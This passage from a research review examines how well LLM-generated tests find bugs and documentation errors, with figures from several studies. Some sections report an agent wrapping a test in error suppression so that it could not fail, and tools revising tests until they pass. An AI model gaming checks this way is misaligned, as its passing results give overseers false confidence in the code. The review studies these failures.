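| Total | | 7,756 | 30 | 13 | 44 |

Of the 74 reports, 30 (about 41%) were true. The researchers considered 17 of those too minor to pass on, so a developer who read all 74 would have found 13 worth acting on, fewer than one in five. Maintainers have since fixed ten of the 13. Each of the nine projects had at least one true report, and any false alarms in the other 25 would lower the precision.

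The researchers attribute the lower precision to an older model, GPT-4o mini, and to poor documentation. The rarity of real inconsistencies probably matters at least as much. False alarms occurred in 0.6% of the functions checked, compared with 3.8% of the consistent pairs in the benchmark, but true reports occurred in only 0.4% of the functions.

Some true reports did not concern a false statement. According to the documentation for Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, one method returns a random whole number between any two limits. The method crashed when the lower limit was close to the largest possible value because a rounding error pushed the result out of range, so the fault lay in the code. In RustQuant, a finance library, a function that sets a price returned the difference between the old and new prices, while the generated tests checked for the new price. The documentation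 didn't mention the difference, and the maintainers improved it, but it contained no false statements.

### An agent that investigates its own failures

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) also counts only failures that survive further checks, but a language model makes the first judgement. The paper uses property-based tests, which state a general rule and try it on many automatically generated inputs. For example, one function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service splits a dictionary (a collection of labelled values) into smaller pieces, and joining the pieces should restore the original. The test tried random dictionaries and failed on one with two entries, because the function returned the first piece over and over.

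The agent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets its models read files and run commands. It reads a module's source code and documentation, looks at how other code calls the module, and proposes properties to test. The researchers told it to propose only properties "that the code is explicitly claiming to have" in its documentation, in comments or through the way other code uses it. The agent then writes and runs tests with Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing.

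When a test fails, the agent checks whether it can reproduce the failure in a short separate script, whether a real user or caller could supply the failing input, and whether the code is really meant to have the property being tested. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent revises the test and tries again. Otherwise it writes a bug report with the failing input and, if possible, a fix. The agent also has to examine whether passing tests check anything. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a run in which the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors. Once it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

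Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. They chose 30 by hand, half of them from Python's standard library, and drew 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 reports on 933 modules. To estimate how many were right, the researchers had Claude score all the reports, then checked 50 drawn at random from the top 80%. They judged 56% of these to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

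Two researchers judged the 50 reports independently before discussing their disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each accepted a little over half of the reports, they agreed on about two in three. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty. Even with a failing input and an explanation, these specialists in testing often could not tell whether a failure was a bug.

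The researchers then wrote a stricter scoring guide, had Claude apply it to all 984 reports, and examined the 21 that received full marks. Of these, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. As with CASCADE, the stricter filter raises precision but discards most of the real findings. If half of the 984 reports were valid, these 21 include less than 4% of the valid ones.

Generating the reports cost $5.56 each, or about $10 per valid bug, but checking them was expensive. In a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to examine the most serious candidates, which took an average of one hour per bug. The researchers dropped any bug that an expert doubted, then checked the rest again themselves before contacting maintainers. An hour of expert time costs far more than $10, which supports the argument that a method should save human attention first.

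The researchers sent five reports from the first phase to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. One concerned NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, where a function that should produce only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. The agent correctly identified the bug, but its suggested fix, replacing negative results with zero, was wrong. The researchers traced the problem to an unstable calculation and rewrote it. A confirmed failure doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is correct.

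### Failures that expose unclear intent

Even when a test failure is reproducible, it can be unclear whether the code is wrong. The `LookupDict` class in the Python library requests builds on `dict`, Python's ordinary dictionary type. The agent inferred from the class's name and its use of `dict` that it should behave like a dictionary, but the agent's test failed because `LookupDict` doesn't behave like one.

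People had already disagreed about this in a 2022 GitHub discussion. One participant said the class includes all of a dictionary's methods. Another called that false and showed that the method for listing the keys returned an empty list. Maaz and colleagues report that the maintainer did not mean the class to work like a dictionary. The failing test accurately showed the class's behaviour, but its expected result was a guess based on the class's name. Running the test again, or asking a second model to write a class with that name, might well confirm the guess.

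The agent's report on python-dateutil, a date library, is more complicated. The library can calculate the date of Easter in three ways. The agent tested whether the result always fell on a Sunday in March or April and found two apparent errors for the year 2480. One method returned 19 April, which is a Friday according to Python, and another returned 5 May, a Sunday outside those months.

Both results refer to the same day. According to the documentation for dateutil's *easter*, the first method gives the date in the old Julian calendar, and the second converts it to today's Gregorian calendar. In 2480 the calendars will be 16 days apart, so 19 April in one is 5 May in the other. Python treats every date as Gregorian, so it gives the wrong weekday for the Julian one. The rule that Easter falls in March or April holds for the Western date, but Orthodox Easter can fall in May. The maintainers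 replied that the library worked as intended, but acknowledged that its behaviour was confusing.

The test printed in that report could not have failed, because it ignores every error, including the one Python raises when a test's own check fails. The dates came from the agent's separate script. The agent had caught the same kind of mistake in the run described above, but it missed this one when it reviewed its own work.

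A similar dispute arose over one of CASCADE's reports, about a method that computes a hash, a number that programs use to compare and look up objects. The method's behaviour differed slightly from its documentation but still met Java's general rules for hashes, and the maintainers did not accept this as an inconsistency. Kiecker and colleagues reclassified the report as minor. In such cases, a second run or a second model can confirm that the code differs from what the test expects, but only the people responsible for the code can say which behaviour they want.

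### Results with newer models

Hypothesis has released the agent of Maaz and colleagues as a command for Claude Code. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including databases, compilers and job schedulers. They let the finished tests run on many more inputs and examined a random sample of 30 distinct failures. Only nine were real, although the agent had already revised tests that it considered wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Most raw failures from the generated tests were therefore still false alarms, even with a much stronger model than the one in CASCADE.

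In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues added two filters. A model first discarded failures it classified as false alarms, and then a person read and reproduced each remaining candidate. Of the 180 bugs they reported, developers have confirmed 109 and rejected three, and 68 await an answer. So at least 61% of the reports were right, as were 97% of those the developers answered. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Nobody reviewed the failures the model discarded, so the study does not show how many real bugs the model's filtering lost.

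One of the tests resembles CASCADE's second step. The program cronie runs jobs at set times and, according to its manual, can schedule a job for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python program that follows the manual and compared its schedule with cronie's. For one such schedule, cronie also listed a run on Monday, which the manual rules out. In a test of the database PostgreSQL, the agent instead compared two of PostgreSQL's own functions that should give the same answer, so the comparison doesn't depend on a model's second reading of the documentation.

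Another way to confirm a failure is to investigate it further. *LogicHunter* (2026) tests three popular frameworks for building AI agents. After a failure, a model looks up the documentation, inspects the running program and runs more tests before deciding whether to report a bug. This method had a precision of 91%. The tool found 40 new bugs, and developers confirmed 30 of them. People can also guide the work directly. *Ephyra* (2026) describes interactive sessions in which coding agents wrote property-based tests. These sessions found 167 confirmed bugs in six open-source systems.

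CASCADE's low recall may also be partly due to its small model. *PBT-Bench* (2026) gave agents 100 problems based on real Python libraries with planted bugs. A test counted as finding a bug only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected version. The best agent found 83% of the bugs. The designers chose bugs that tests based on the documentation could expose, so this figure isn't comparable with CASCADE's 21%. But it suggests that good tests can find more than a fifth of errors even under a strict rule for confirming failures.

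A passing test can be weak evidence even when the test itself has been checked. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used generated tests to review code changes (patches) written by coding agents. They kept a test only if it first failed on the unpatched code because the requested behaviour was missing. Of the patches that changed any code, about 30% were acceptable and about 70% were defective. When the test passed after the patch, the patch was acceptable in only 30% of cases, so a pass left the odds roughly unchanged. When the test still failed, the patch was defective in 82% of cases, which is only about 12 percentage points above the overall rate. Both the pass and fail percentages are based on only about 20 patches.

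The case for a strict rule also depends on how much work a false alarm creates. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), Becker, Chen and colleagues generated tests that passed on the existing code and failed on a proposed change. Automatic filters removed about 70% of the failures that people would otherwise have had to review. The researchers contacted engineers about 41 of the remaining failures, and eight (about 20%) turned out to be bugs. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures in live systems.

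That precision is lower than CASCADE's in the field, but the engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Becker and colleagues sent them a short message that described the change in behaviour and asked whether they had expected it, instead of asking them to read a test. The engineers had just written the code and knew what they wanted it to do. A maintainer who receives a report about someone else's ten-year-old comment may need much longer to answer the same question.

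## The case that generated tests repeat what the code does

Kiecker and colleagues draw no conclusion from a passing test. Other researchers have studied one reason a pass can mean little. A language model that can see the code tends to work out what the code returns and use that as the expected result, so the test passes whether the code is right or wrong.

Older test generators repeat the code's behaviour on purpose. EvoSuite runs the code, records the result and writes tests that check for the same result in future. Programmers use these tests for regression testing, which means checking that a later change has not broken something that used to work. The tests cannot reveal a mistake already in the code, because they treat its present behaviour as correct. A language model might do better, since it can also use names and comments as clues to what the programmer wanted.

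### Judging a correct check of faulty code

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined this on 24 open-source Java projects in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* They showed a model a method, a test that called it, and a check on the result, and asked whether the check was correct. The model saw either the original method or a version with a small planted fault. A correct check describes what the method should do, so the right answer is the same for both versions. The table gives the share of correct checks that each model accepted when it also had the documentation and the whole class. The GPT-5 mini results come from a smaller follow-up experiment in the same paper.

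| Model | Original code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model accepted fewer correct checks when the code was faulty. GPT-5 mini did best on correct code and second best, after Codestral, on faulty code, but it also had the largest drop. A model that reads code more accurately will more often detect that a correct check contradicts faulty code, and it then has to determine which is wrong. In one case, a method should have returned Java's largest whole number. A model rejected the check for that number with the explanation that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code.

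Warning GPT-4o mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern. Meaningful names improved accuracy. When the researchers replaced names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` and `path` in developer-written tests with `test0` and `var0`, accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. The models wrote their own checks only when the code was correct. When it was faulty, they only judged checks they were given. The wrong checks were also not chosen to match the planted faults. The results therefore show that faulty code leads models to reject correct checks, but not that it leads them to write wrong ones.

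### Writing tests from faulty code

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests for 470 short programming tasks. Each model worked from five different combinations of task description and code. The faulty programs were failed attempts by language models, not programs with planted faults. A test counted as correct if it passed on the reference solution, and a faulty program counted as caught if a correct test failed on it. The figures are averages over three benchmarks.

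| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

When the prompt included faulty code, fewer than half of the tests were correct, even if the model also had the description. But adding the description raised the share of faulty programs the models caught from 42% to 63%.

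Faulty code influenced the results that the tests expected, but the models did not simply copy it. Of the tests they wrote from faulty code alone, 47% passed on the reference solution and only 35% passed on the faulty code, so the models often failed to work out what a program would return. The influence shows in the comparison with tests written from correct code, of which 26% passed on the faulty code. On the same tasks, a model's own faulty code lowered the share of correct tests by 8.5 points, compared with 17.1 points for faulty code from elsewhere.

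Huang and colleagues also report that bug detection in real projects fell from 13.5% with correct code to 7.1% with faulty code. This evidence is weaker because they kept only 41 of 993 tasks (the models rarely wrote a correct test for the others) and because two of the 11 models account for about four fifths of the difference.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used five newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and subtler faults. For each task, they collected wrong solutions written by models, dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the one that failed the fewest. A generated test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the wrong solution and passed on the reference solution. The models could repair tests that did not compile, but they did not revise tests that failed.

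Models that saw only the task description detected about 25% of the faults. When the conversation already contained the faulty solution as the model's own answer, they detected about 14%. Detection fell in all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points. It fell by a similar amount when the description and the faulty code were in a fresh prompt. Removing the description from that prompt lowered detection by another 1.9 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

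The description helped much more in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, perhaps because the faults in the programs were easier to catch. Almost any correct test exposes a program that is wrong on most inputs. If a program is wrong on only a few inputs, a test has to use one of those inputs, where the description and the code disagree. A comment with one false statement resembles this harder case, since the rest of the comment matches the code. A model that saw both the comment and the code might well take its expected result from the code and miss the false statement. This supports Kang and colleagues' decision to hide the method's body.

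Konstantinou and colleagues also found that tests written from the description alone often reached fewer faults than the others but detected the most. The other tests therefore probably missed faults because of their expected results, though the researchers did not examine these directly. Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests did not close the gap. Even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than a full description combined with faulty code.

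Copying explains only part of the poor performance, however, since the models missed three quarters of the faults even without seeing the code.

Models sometimes ignore the code in the prompt. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made one-line changes that altered the behaviour of short public programs and asked eight models to write passing tests for the changed versions. Of 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed, and 99% of those passed on the original program. One program counted distinct strings, and the change made it skip the last one. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that used ten strings and expected the answer 10, but the changed program returned 9.

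Haroon and colleagues count this as a weakness because they had asked for tests of the code as given. But if the change had been a mistake, the same test would have revealed it. The models may have remembered these programs from training, which would not help them with new or private code. The 99% figure is also partly due to the researchers keeping only programs for which a model had already written a fully passing set of tests.

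### Faults planted in 145 pull requests

The experiments so far mostly concern short programs at a single moment. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied larger projects over time. They used 145 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. All 145 had been accepted by the projects, and the researchers treated the resulting code as correct. They then proceeded as follows:

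1. They planted small faults in and around the functions that each pull request had changed, for example by replacing a plus with a minus or altering a constant. This produced 60,780 faulty versions.
2. They discarded the versions that the project's own tests caught, because developers would probably not have accepted those.
3. They gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the faulty version. If it never succeeded, they discarded the version. This left 17,538.
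4. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and asked for a test that ran the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed on the faulty code. It never saw the correct version.
5. They ran the final test on both the faulty and the correct code.

Existing tools would throw away a test that still failed after the last turn, but the researchers kept these tests so that they could count them. The two results place each test in one of four classes:

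| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fail | Pass | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Pass | Fail | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Pass | Pass | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fail | Fail | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests passed only if the code showed the faulty behaviour, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. If a developer later repaired the function, the test would fail, and the developer would have to work out whether the repair or the test was wrong.

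A developer who had only the faulty code would see which tests passed or failed, but not which of the four classes each test belonged to. Of the tests that passed, between 11% and 29% were fault-enforcing, depending on the project, and the rest were weak. Most tests that passed therefore did so because they could not detect the fault, not because they repeated it. Of the tests that failed, only 11% to 14% had found the planted fault, and the rest also failed on the correct code.

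Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, planting the same fault again in each new version of the code. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, came to detect their fault. The projects' own tests detected the fault at some point in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

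The high survival rate is partly due to the experiment's design. A test that checks for a particular wrong result will usually keep passing as long as someone keeps reinserting the same fault. The design also gave nobody a chance to notice the fault and repair it, as might happen in a real project. The experiment shows that ordinary changes to the surrounding code seldom expose such a test.

To see whether the faults could build up, Charoosaei and colleagues added them one after another to the same code, each with its fault-enforcing test. The code ended up with an average of 10 to 13 faults and a maximum of 24. For 83% to 92% of them, the test still required the faulty behaviour. Other faults in the code changed the result in only 55 of 44,974 test runs. The projects' own tests caught 14% to 30% of the faults individually. The researchers describe the experiment as a deliberately severe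 stress test, not a model of how real faults accumulate.

### Revising tests until they pass

A test reveals a fault by failing on the faulty code, but many tools accept only passing tests. Such a tool would have thrown away every fault-revealing test in the table. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool at Meta that accepts a test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, gave buggy code written by people to tools including CoverAgent and CoverUp. They found that the tools could reject tests that revealed bugs and keep tests that treated the buggy behaviour as correct.

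The odds formula from document testing shows what this does to the pass rate. Each pass multiplies the odds by p1/p2, the chance of passing for an accurate claim divided by the chance for an inaccurate one. If a system rewrites or discards tests until all of them pass, both chances become 1:

```
p1/p2 = 1/1 = 1
odds after ten passes = 4 × 1^10 = 4
```

Odds of 4 to 1 remain 4 to 1 however many tests pass. A user who did not know about the revisions and still assumed that p1 was 0.8 and p2 was 0.6 would calculate odds of about 71 to 1 and be almost 99% confident in the claim, even though the passing tests provided no evidence for it.

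A few revisions are enough to remove most of the information. Suppose each new attempt has the same chance of passing as the first, and the system stops at the first pass:

| Attempts allowed | Passes if the claim is accurate | Passes if it is inaccurate | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 96% | 84% | 1.14 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.6% | 1.06 |
| 6 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 1.004 |

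The information can disappear after a single revision, because the error message often contains the actual result. For the "HELLO world!" test, the message would show that the test expected true and got false, so the model could make the test pass just by changing the expected result. Hiding the method's body does not prevent this, since the message still shows what the method returned.

The discarded failures are still informative if the system records them. With the same chances of passing, an average of eight out of ten tests would pass on the first attempt for an accurate claim and six for an inaccurate one. To use the formula, a user who sees six passing tests must also know that the system discarded four others.

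Repairing a test so that it compiles is less harmful than repairing it so that it passes, because compiler errors do not show what the method returned. Konstantinou and colleagues allowed only compilation repairs in their 2026 experiment, so a rule that keeps only passing tests cannot explain why detection fell from 25% to 14%. Charoosaei and colleagues used both faulty code and repeated revision, and acknowledge that their results do not separate the two effects.

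### Planted faults and coverage tools

The faults in the pull requests were artificial. Charoosaei and colleagues say that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. Step 3 had also removed every fault for which a model could not write a successful test. Both points suggest that generated tests would reveal even fewer real faults. The share of tests that enforce faults might also differ for real faults, but the experiment does not show in which direction. The experiment used only one small model. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that a stronger model might write more tests that enforce faults, because it would more closely follow the instruction to write passing tests, but they did not test this.

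The tools' purpose also limits how far the results apply to comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write a passing test that ran the changed lines, and it was not told separately what the pull request was meant to achieve. Recording the code's current behaviour was a reasonable way to write such a test. Kang and colleagues and Kiecker and colleagues instead gave the model a claim to test, hid the method's body and did not revise tests merely because they failed. The pull request results therefore do not show how often these two groups' tests take expected results from the code. They are more relevant to a coding assistant that reads a function, writes a comment and tests for it, and revises the tests until they all pass.

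## The case for taking expected results from the intended behaviour

In most of the experiments on repeated faults, the model that wrote the tests could see the code. But a model can write tests from only a statement of what the code should do, and take the expected results from that statement. Programmers who practise test-driven development do something similar, since they write the tests before the code exists.

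Expected results can depend on the code even if the test writer never sees it, because the statement of intent may come from the code. This happens when one model describes a faulty function and another writes tests from the description. *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of the field by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), therefore separates what the test writer sees from where the expected behaviour comes from. The experiments in this section use statements of intent that range from descriptions a model wrote from faulty code to requirements documents written before the code.

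### A description in place of the code

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tried the least independent source, a description that a model writes from the faulty code itself. They used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, the bug collection that Kang and colleagues also used. The methods cover 233 real bugs in 17 projects, and each method has a faulty and a fixed version. They ran 11 models in 13 configurations, because two of the models can work with or without step-by-step reasoning.

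Each model first used the faulty code to write a docstring, a comment that describes what a method does. Its instructions were to describe the method's purpose, with a warning that the code might contain a bug. The model then wrote tests from a second prompt, which contained the docstring in place of the method's body, along with the method's name and inputs and some information about its class.

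The researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the fixed version of the method, which gives the same four classes as in the pull request experiment. The most important here are fault-revealing tests, which fail only on the faulty version, and fault-enforcing tests, which fail only on the fixed one.

One of the bugs was in the method `equals` in the Java library commons-lang. The method should compare the contents of two texts even if they are stored as different types of object. The faulty version returned false when comparing "abc" stored as a `String` with "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`. A model given this code wrote a test that expected false. When given only the docstring, it wrote a test that expected true, which exposed the bug.

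The table compares four prompts, averaged over the 13 configurations. Percentages are shares of all the tests that a configuration wrote.

| What the test writer saw | Fault-revealing tests | Fault-enforcing tests | Methods with a fault-revealing test | Methods with a fault-enforcing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring only | 187 (4.5%) | 113 (2.7%) | 73 | 48 |
| Faulty code only | 104 (3.0%) | 138 (3.8%) | 45 | 62 |
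| Neither | 95 (2.5%) | 64 (1.6%) | 55 | 29 |
| Docstring and faulty code | 122 (3.2%) | 146 (3.8%) | 52 | 61 |

When models saw the docstring instead of the faulty code, their tests revealed the faults in 73 methods (23%), up from 45 (14%). Models that saw the fixed code wrote 304 fault-revealing tests and only 16 fault-enforcing ones. The docstring therefore recovered about two fifths of the fault-revealing tests lost when models saw the faulty code, but it removed only a fifth of the extra fault-enforcing ones.

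When given neither code nor docstring, the models had to guess the behaviour from the method's name and its class. They still revealed faults in more methods than when they were shown the faulty code. However, about 43% of the tests they wrote this way were useless because they passed on neither version, compared with 19% of the tests written from a docstring.

Giving the model the docstring along with the code hardly helped. It produced 18 more fault-revealing tests than the code alone, but also eight more fault-enforcing ones. Konstantinou and colleagues saw the same pattern with task descriptions that did not come from the code. A likely reason is that the code gives an exact result for every input, while a description usually leaves some results open. For example, "Compares the contents of two texts" does not mention `StringBuilder`, so a model without the code has to work out the expected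 result from the method's purpose. If the model also has the code, it can take the result from it, which in this case is wrong. On this explanation, the docstring helps mainly because it omits the code's exact results, so including the code removes the benefit. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a more demanding prompt, which asked the model to look for logical mistakes and missing safeguards in the code, then write a docstring for a corrected version. Tests from these docstrings revealed faults in 87 methods, and the average number of fault-enforcing tests fell to 87. The same analysis did not make up for seeing the faulty code when the model wrote the tests directly. With the code still in the prompt, the model revealed faults in only 54 methods and wrote 174 fault-enforcing tests.

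Hiding the code only partly prevented the models from adding fault-enforcing tests when they revised their work. In a further experiment, the models went through three rounds of receiving error messages from tests that had failed to run and trying again. This added an average of 36 fault-revealing and 18 fault-enforcing tests when the models were given the docstring, compared with 18 fault-revealing and 32 fault-enforcing tests when they were given the code.

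### Better test writers were easier to mislead

The configurations that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some configurations wrote nearly twice as many tests as others and so had more of every class. For shares instead of counts, the correlation was 0.72, which is still strong, though it comes from only 13 configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share on both measures.

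A model that takes expected results from the code, and is good at working out what the code returns, will write correct tests for correct code and wrong tests for faulty code. This could explain why GPT-5 mini was much less accurate on faulty code in the experiment on judging checks. If it does, better models will not solve the problem as long as they take expected results from the code.

Zhao and colleagues found the same influence in the probabilities that models assign to text. They had three openly available models calculate how likely each test was, given either the faulty or the fixed code. For DeepSeek-V3, the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the fault-enforcing tests rose from −1.31 with the fixed code to −1.21 with the faulty code, which makes each token about 10% more likely on average. Fault-revealing tests became less likely with the faulty code.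 The other two models showed the same two changes.

Fault-enforcing tests were, however, a small minority. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject Huang and colleagues' measure, which counted every test that passed on faulty code as misled.

### Tracing an error from the description to the tests

Two people read 636 docstrings to find out whether a wrong description leads to wrong tests, which the averages do not show. The docstrings included one per method from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the configurations with the largest and the smallest reduction in methods with fault-enforcing tests. All came from the prompt that asked the model to look for bugs. The readers independently judged whether each docstring kept the bug and whether it described the correct behaviour, then settled their disagreements.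 Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.77 and 0.84, much higher than in the study by Maaz and colleagues.

| Model | What the docstring did | Docstrings | Led to a fault-enforcing test | Led to a fault-revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Kept the bug | 48 | 24 (50%) | 6 (13%) |
| Gemini | Described the correct behaviour | 198 | 13 (7%) | 80 (40%) |
| Gemini | Neither | 72 | 6 (8%) | 14 (19%) |
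| Qwen | Kept the bug | 66 | 23 (35%) | 14 (21%) |
| Qwen | Described the correct behaviour | 151 | 11 (7%) | 55 (36%) |
| Qwen | Neither | 101 | 6 (6%) | 17 (17%) |

For Gemini, 24 of the 48 docstrings that kept the bug led to at least one fault-enforcing test, compared with 19 of the other 270. For Qwen, the figures were 23 of 66 and 17 of 252. Docstrings that kept the bug were therefore five to seven times as likely as the others to lead to such a test. Some of the difference may come from the methods, since a bug that is hard to notice in the code may also be hard to test for. But this is the most direct evidence discussed so far that an error in a description carries over into the tests, because the researchers checked both the docstring and the tests for each method.

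A method in a charting library shows how this happens. The method builds a piece of a web page from a text, and the faulty version inserted the text without escaping it (neutralising characters that have a special meaning in web pages). A docstring from the simpler prompt said that the text "should be properly escaped", which left the escaping to the method's caller. That was a fair description of the faulty code, and it led to three fault-enforcing tests and no fault-revealing ones. The docstring from the more demanding prompt said that the method itself escapes the text, and it led to five fault-revealing tests.

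The table also shows how often tests exposed a false comment. A docstring that describes the correct behaviour is false as a description of the faulty code, just as "case insensitive" was false of `startsWithAny`. Tests exposed the disagreement for 80 of Gemini's 198 such docstrings (40%) and 55 of Qwen's 151 (36%). In the other cases, no test both failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code, even though the test writer was given a false claim and could not see the method's body.

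A docstring that describes the buggy behaviour, however, is accurate about the code. Six of these docstrings from Gemini and 14 from Qwen still led to a fault-revealing test, presumably because the model took the expected result from the method's name, the rest of the class or its general knowledge. The test's failure is useful to someone looking for bugs, but it is a false alarm for someone checking whether the docstring matches the code.

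Gemini's docstrings described the correct behaviour for 62% of the methods and Qwen's for 47%. These shares may be lower for private code, because Defects4J is public and the models may have seen the fixed methods in training. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models were not just recalling memorised tests, because their results improved when a docstring replaced the code. But a model that remembered the fixed method would also write a better docstring, so the improvement does not rule out memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that models may lack the knowledge to infer what specialised or proprietary code should do.

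Writing tests from docstrings instead of code added few false alarms. On faulty code, 16.4% of the tests written from the code failed on both versions, compared with 16.2% for the simpler docstrings and 18.2% for the more demanding ones. On fixed code, the share of failing tests rose from 37.5% to 39.0%. Those last two figures probably include tests that did not compile. Excluding those tests, the shares would be about 16% and 19%.

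With the more demanding docstrings, 5% of the tests revealed the fault and 18% failed on both versions, so only about one failure in five revealed it. The proportion would be lower in an ordinary project, because every method in that experiment was faulty. Failures therefore still need to be confirmed, even when the expected results are better.

### Rules written by people

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) used statements of intent that were not derived from the code. They wrote small Python tasks, each with a short request, called a ticket, and a list of about five rules. For example, the function `clamp` forces a number into a given range. The rules require it to raise an error if the lower limit is above the upper one, but the ticket does not mention this case.

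Two Claude models wrote functions from the tickets alone. Of the 48 drafts for the eight main tasks, 30 were faulty, as judged by a hand-written set of tests that no model saw. The usual fault was failing to reject invalid input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote its own tests without seeing the drafts.

| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
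| Ticket, with an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test invalid and extreme inputs | 18 |
| Ticket and the rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket and the rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 |

Haeri and Ghelichi describe the test writer in the fourth row as "equally-informed", but it was not, because the tickets leave out the rules that the drafts broke. A model with only the ticket had to guess them. Writing more tests from the tickets was a poor substitute for knowing the rules. In a further set of tasks based on published standards, such as the format of internet addresses, the researchers combined eight sets of tests written from the tickets. The combined sets caught 15 of 29 faulty drafts, no more than the first two sets had caught. A single set written from the rules caught all 29.

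The size of the advantage is uncertain. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 30 drafts through a different service, it caught all of them even without the rules. The advantage also disappears when the task description is already complete. On HumanEval+, a public set of well-specified programming problems, 22 of 360 drafts were faulty. Tests written from rules caught 13 of them, and tests written from the original descriptions caught 14.

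Rules also reduced false alarms, where tests reject correct code. For example, one function converts a spreadsheet column number to letters and accepts only positive numbers. Without the rules, the test writer repeatedly tried zero and assumed that the function should raise an error, but the reference version returned an empty string. On three tasks of this type, the rules reduced false alarms from 33% of checks to 0%. In another experiment, models rewrote functions from Python's standard library, with the real functions as the reference, and the rules reduced false alarms from 68% of checks to 0%.

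Haeri and Ghelichi also showed the test writer 24 faulty drafts. Without the rules, seeing the drafts reduced the number it caught from seven to zero. With the rules, it still caught all 24. By contrast, both Zhao and colleagues and Konstantinou and colleagues found that a description helped little once the test writer could see the code. The rules may have helped more because they were more exact. A rule such as "if the lower limit is above the upper limit, raise an error" specifies both the input and the result, and each rule had its own test, so the test writer had little left to infer from the code. Splitting a comment into precise statements before writing tests, as Kang and colleagues did, might offer similar protection. Hiding the code is still the safer choice, because this result comes from only 24 drafts of simple functions.

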